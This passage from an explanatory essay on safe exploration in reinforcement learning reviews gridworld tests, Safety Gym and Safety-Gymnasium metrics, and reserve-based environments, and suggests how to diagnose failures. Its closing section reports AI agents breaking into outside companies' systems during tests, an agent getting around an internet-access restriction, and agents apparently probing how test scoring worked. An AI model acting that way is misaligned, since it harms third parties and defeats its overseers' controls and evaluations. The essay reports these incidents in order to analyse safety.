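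The safe-exploration test puts the agent on an island surrounded by water. The agent has to walk to a goal, and if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The hidden measure is identical to the reward, so it doesn't track deaths during training. Leike and colleagues therefore also counted how often the agents entered the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after each had entered the water more than 100 times, when on a real island the first time would have ended the experiment. These figures also exclude the worst quarter of the training runs, which matter most for a safety test but which the researchers removed because results varied so much.

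The agent could observe its distance from the nearest water, but neither algorithm could use this as a safety limit. Rainbow's ε fell steadily from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 of a million steps, so the agent made about 455,000 random moves, regardless of how close it was to water. Since each move covers one square, allowing random moves only at a distance of two or more squares would have prevented every death from exploration. The agent could still have walked into the water if it wrongly rated that move as the best.

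Another environment changes the agent's exploration rate. The agent earns 50 points for reaching some gold and can collect 5 more by drinking a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky raises its ε to 0.9, so it takes the move it rates highest out of four only about a third of the time. As in the cliff-walking exercise, the result depended on the update rule. Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual Q-learning update but learned to walk around the flask with SARSA's. This environment tests how the agent handles an internal variable, but that variable isn't a reserve that can run out.

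### What Safety Gym counts as a failure

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments with safety limits. One of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn.

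By default, each step with an unsafe contact costs 1. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They acknowledge that a long run can average away early harm, and that a steady agent can have the same rate as one that swings between safe and dangerous behavior. The first problem is serious when failures are fatal, because if an agent dies 100 times and then trains for twice as long without dying, its cost rate falls even though it still died 100 times.

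In their results, every figure is relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and averages over all 18 environments.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with an adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO, a trust-region method | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

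By the end of training, the adjustable penalties had removed nearly all of the excess cost, but the agents had still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost while learning. These two results differ partly because the second, the cost rate, includes costs within the limit.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor with more robots and tasks, including some with several agents and some where the agent has only camera images. In the main single-agent comparison, eight safety algorithms stayed within the cost limit in 73 of 160 cases across 20 navigation tasks. The best was PPO with an adjustable penalty, which did so on 14 tasks, although its costs swung noticeably above and below the limit during training. On the tasks that restrict a robot's speed, the paper's table shows algorithms exceeding the limit in four of 48 cases, the worst with a cost 2.38 times the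 limit, although Ji and colleagues write that every algorithm stayed within it.

An agent can also pass a safety test without achieving anything. In a task where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, two of the eight algorithms had zero cost and zero reward.

These costs can't be converted into death rates. In one comparison, Ji and colleagues allowed a total cost of 25 per episode. One agent could average 25 by taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode, and another by taking 250 in one episode out of ten. If a single unsafe step were fatal, the first agent would die in every episode and the second in one out of ten.

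Li and colleagues made two of the successor's navigation tasks fatal by ending the episode when the robot enters a dangerous area. In one of these tasks, a simulated car survived an average of 556 out of a possible 1,000 steps with Safe-CRL, compared with 465 with the older method. Lasting about half an episode on average is still far from the standard that 300 clean runs would support.

### Tests with reserves

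Neither Safety Gym nor its successor includes energy or any other reserve among its main safety limits. An algorithm could do well on every task without having to explore less when its battery is low or more when its food has run out.

Environments with reserves exist, but researchers built them to study other questions. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) studies food sharing in a grid where each agent's energy falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 when it eats. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so an agent that starts at zero and finds no food lasts 333 steps. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also ends the episode at −1, but an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it. An agent with no partner can't recover from that point, so a test should count the failure at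 −0.7.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) gives its agents several needs at once. The agents see only the squares around them and must learn while their reserves of each resource run down. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful meets its need for that resource while its other needs grow.

A test of state-dependent exploration could combine these designs with the island. The designer would start agents at many energy levels and distances from the water, make drowning permanent, and remove the familiar food source in some runs. The designer could then see whether the agent explores less when its reserves are low and food is available, and more when the food has gone.

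### Signs of failure and how to diagnose them

An agent that stops exploring can starve by returning to its usual food source after the food is gone, and its behavior looks normal until near the end. To find the cause, the designer can remove the food from that source several times, with the agent's reserves at a different level each time. If the agent leaves when its reserves are high but stays when they are low, its rule probably responds to reserves without considering whether staying is fatal. If it never leaves, its exploration rate ε may have fallen too far with age, or it may be too slow to lower its estimate of the source's value. Raising ε alone would help to distinguish these two causes.

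Hoarding is harder to recognize because a hoarder survives well. It keeps its reserves nearly always full but hardly explores. The agent may overestimate the danger, or it may be rewarded for having full reserves. With the squared drive used earlier, a fruit robot with 55 of its 60 units earns 25 points for topping up its battery, whether or not it needs the charge. To find the cause, the designer can lower the set point to 40 units and change nothing else. If the robot then starts exploring, the reward was keeping it at the shed. If it doesn't, its estimate of danger is the more likely cause. Some hoarding is reasonable when the agent doesn't know its requirements well, so the designer also has to measure how much reward the agent gives up by hoarding.

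Some agents explore often and learn nothing. A risk budget can cause this because it permits the most exploration where the agent is most certain of safety, usually in places it has already been. If the fruit robot makes 1,000 exploratory moves on the ten squares nearest the shed, it can try each of the four moves on each square 25 times and still know nothing about the northern rows. Because a high exploration rate doesn't show that the agent is learning, the designer has to check whether its predictions improve. The test suggested earlier for animals, removing the familiar food source, also works here.

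When the danger estimate is at fault, deaths occur in states that the agent rated safe. The designer can group exploratory actions by their estimated danger and compare each group's estimate with its actual death rate. A thousand actions with an estimated danger of 0.001 should cause about one death, so eight deaths would be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. The groups should also separate familiar states from new ones, since accurate estimates in the many familiar states can hide inaccurate estimates in the new ones.

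Leike and colleagues directly test how agents behave in new states. Their agents learn to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the researchers then move the bridge one square up or down. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. On the new map, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The average score combines these two failures, so a test of survival has to count them separately.

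*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers add repeatable disturbances to a robot's commands, its sensor readings and the way its mass responds to forces. A designer could use similar disturbances to make the fruit robot's gauge read two units too high or give it a heavier load, and then test every method under the same conditions. It also helps to record the lowest charge the robot had to spare in each run, because a robot that never failed may have kept a comfortable margin or repeatedly reached the shed with one unit left.

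### When the dangerous action is deliberate

Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning also explore, partly through random sampling of the text they produce. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent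 in training got around a restriction on its internet access. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Such purposeful conduct falls under g in the hazard formula, the chance that the agent's preferred action is itself harmful, so reducing random exploration alone would not address it.
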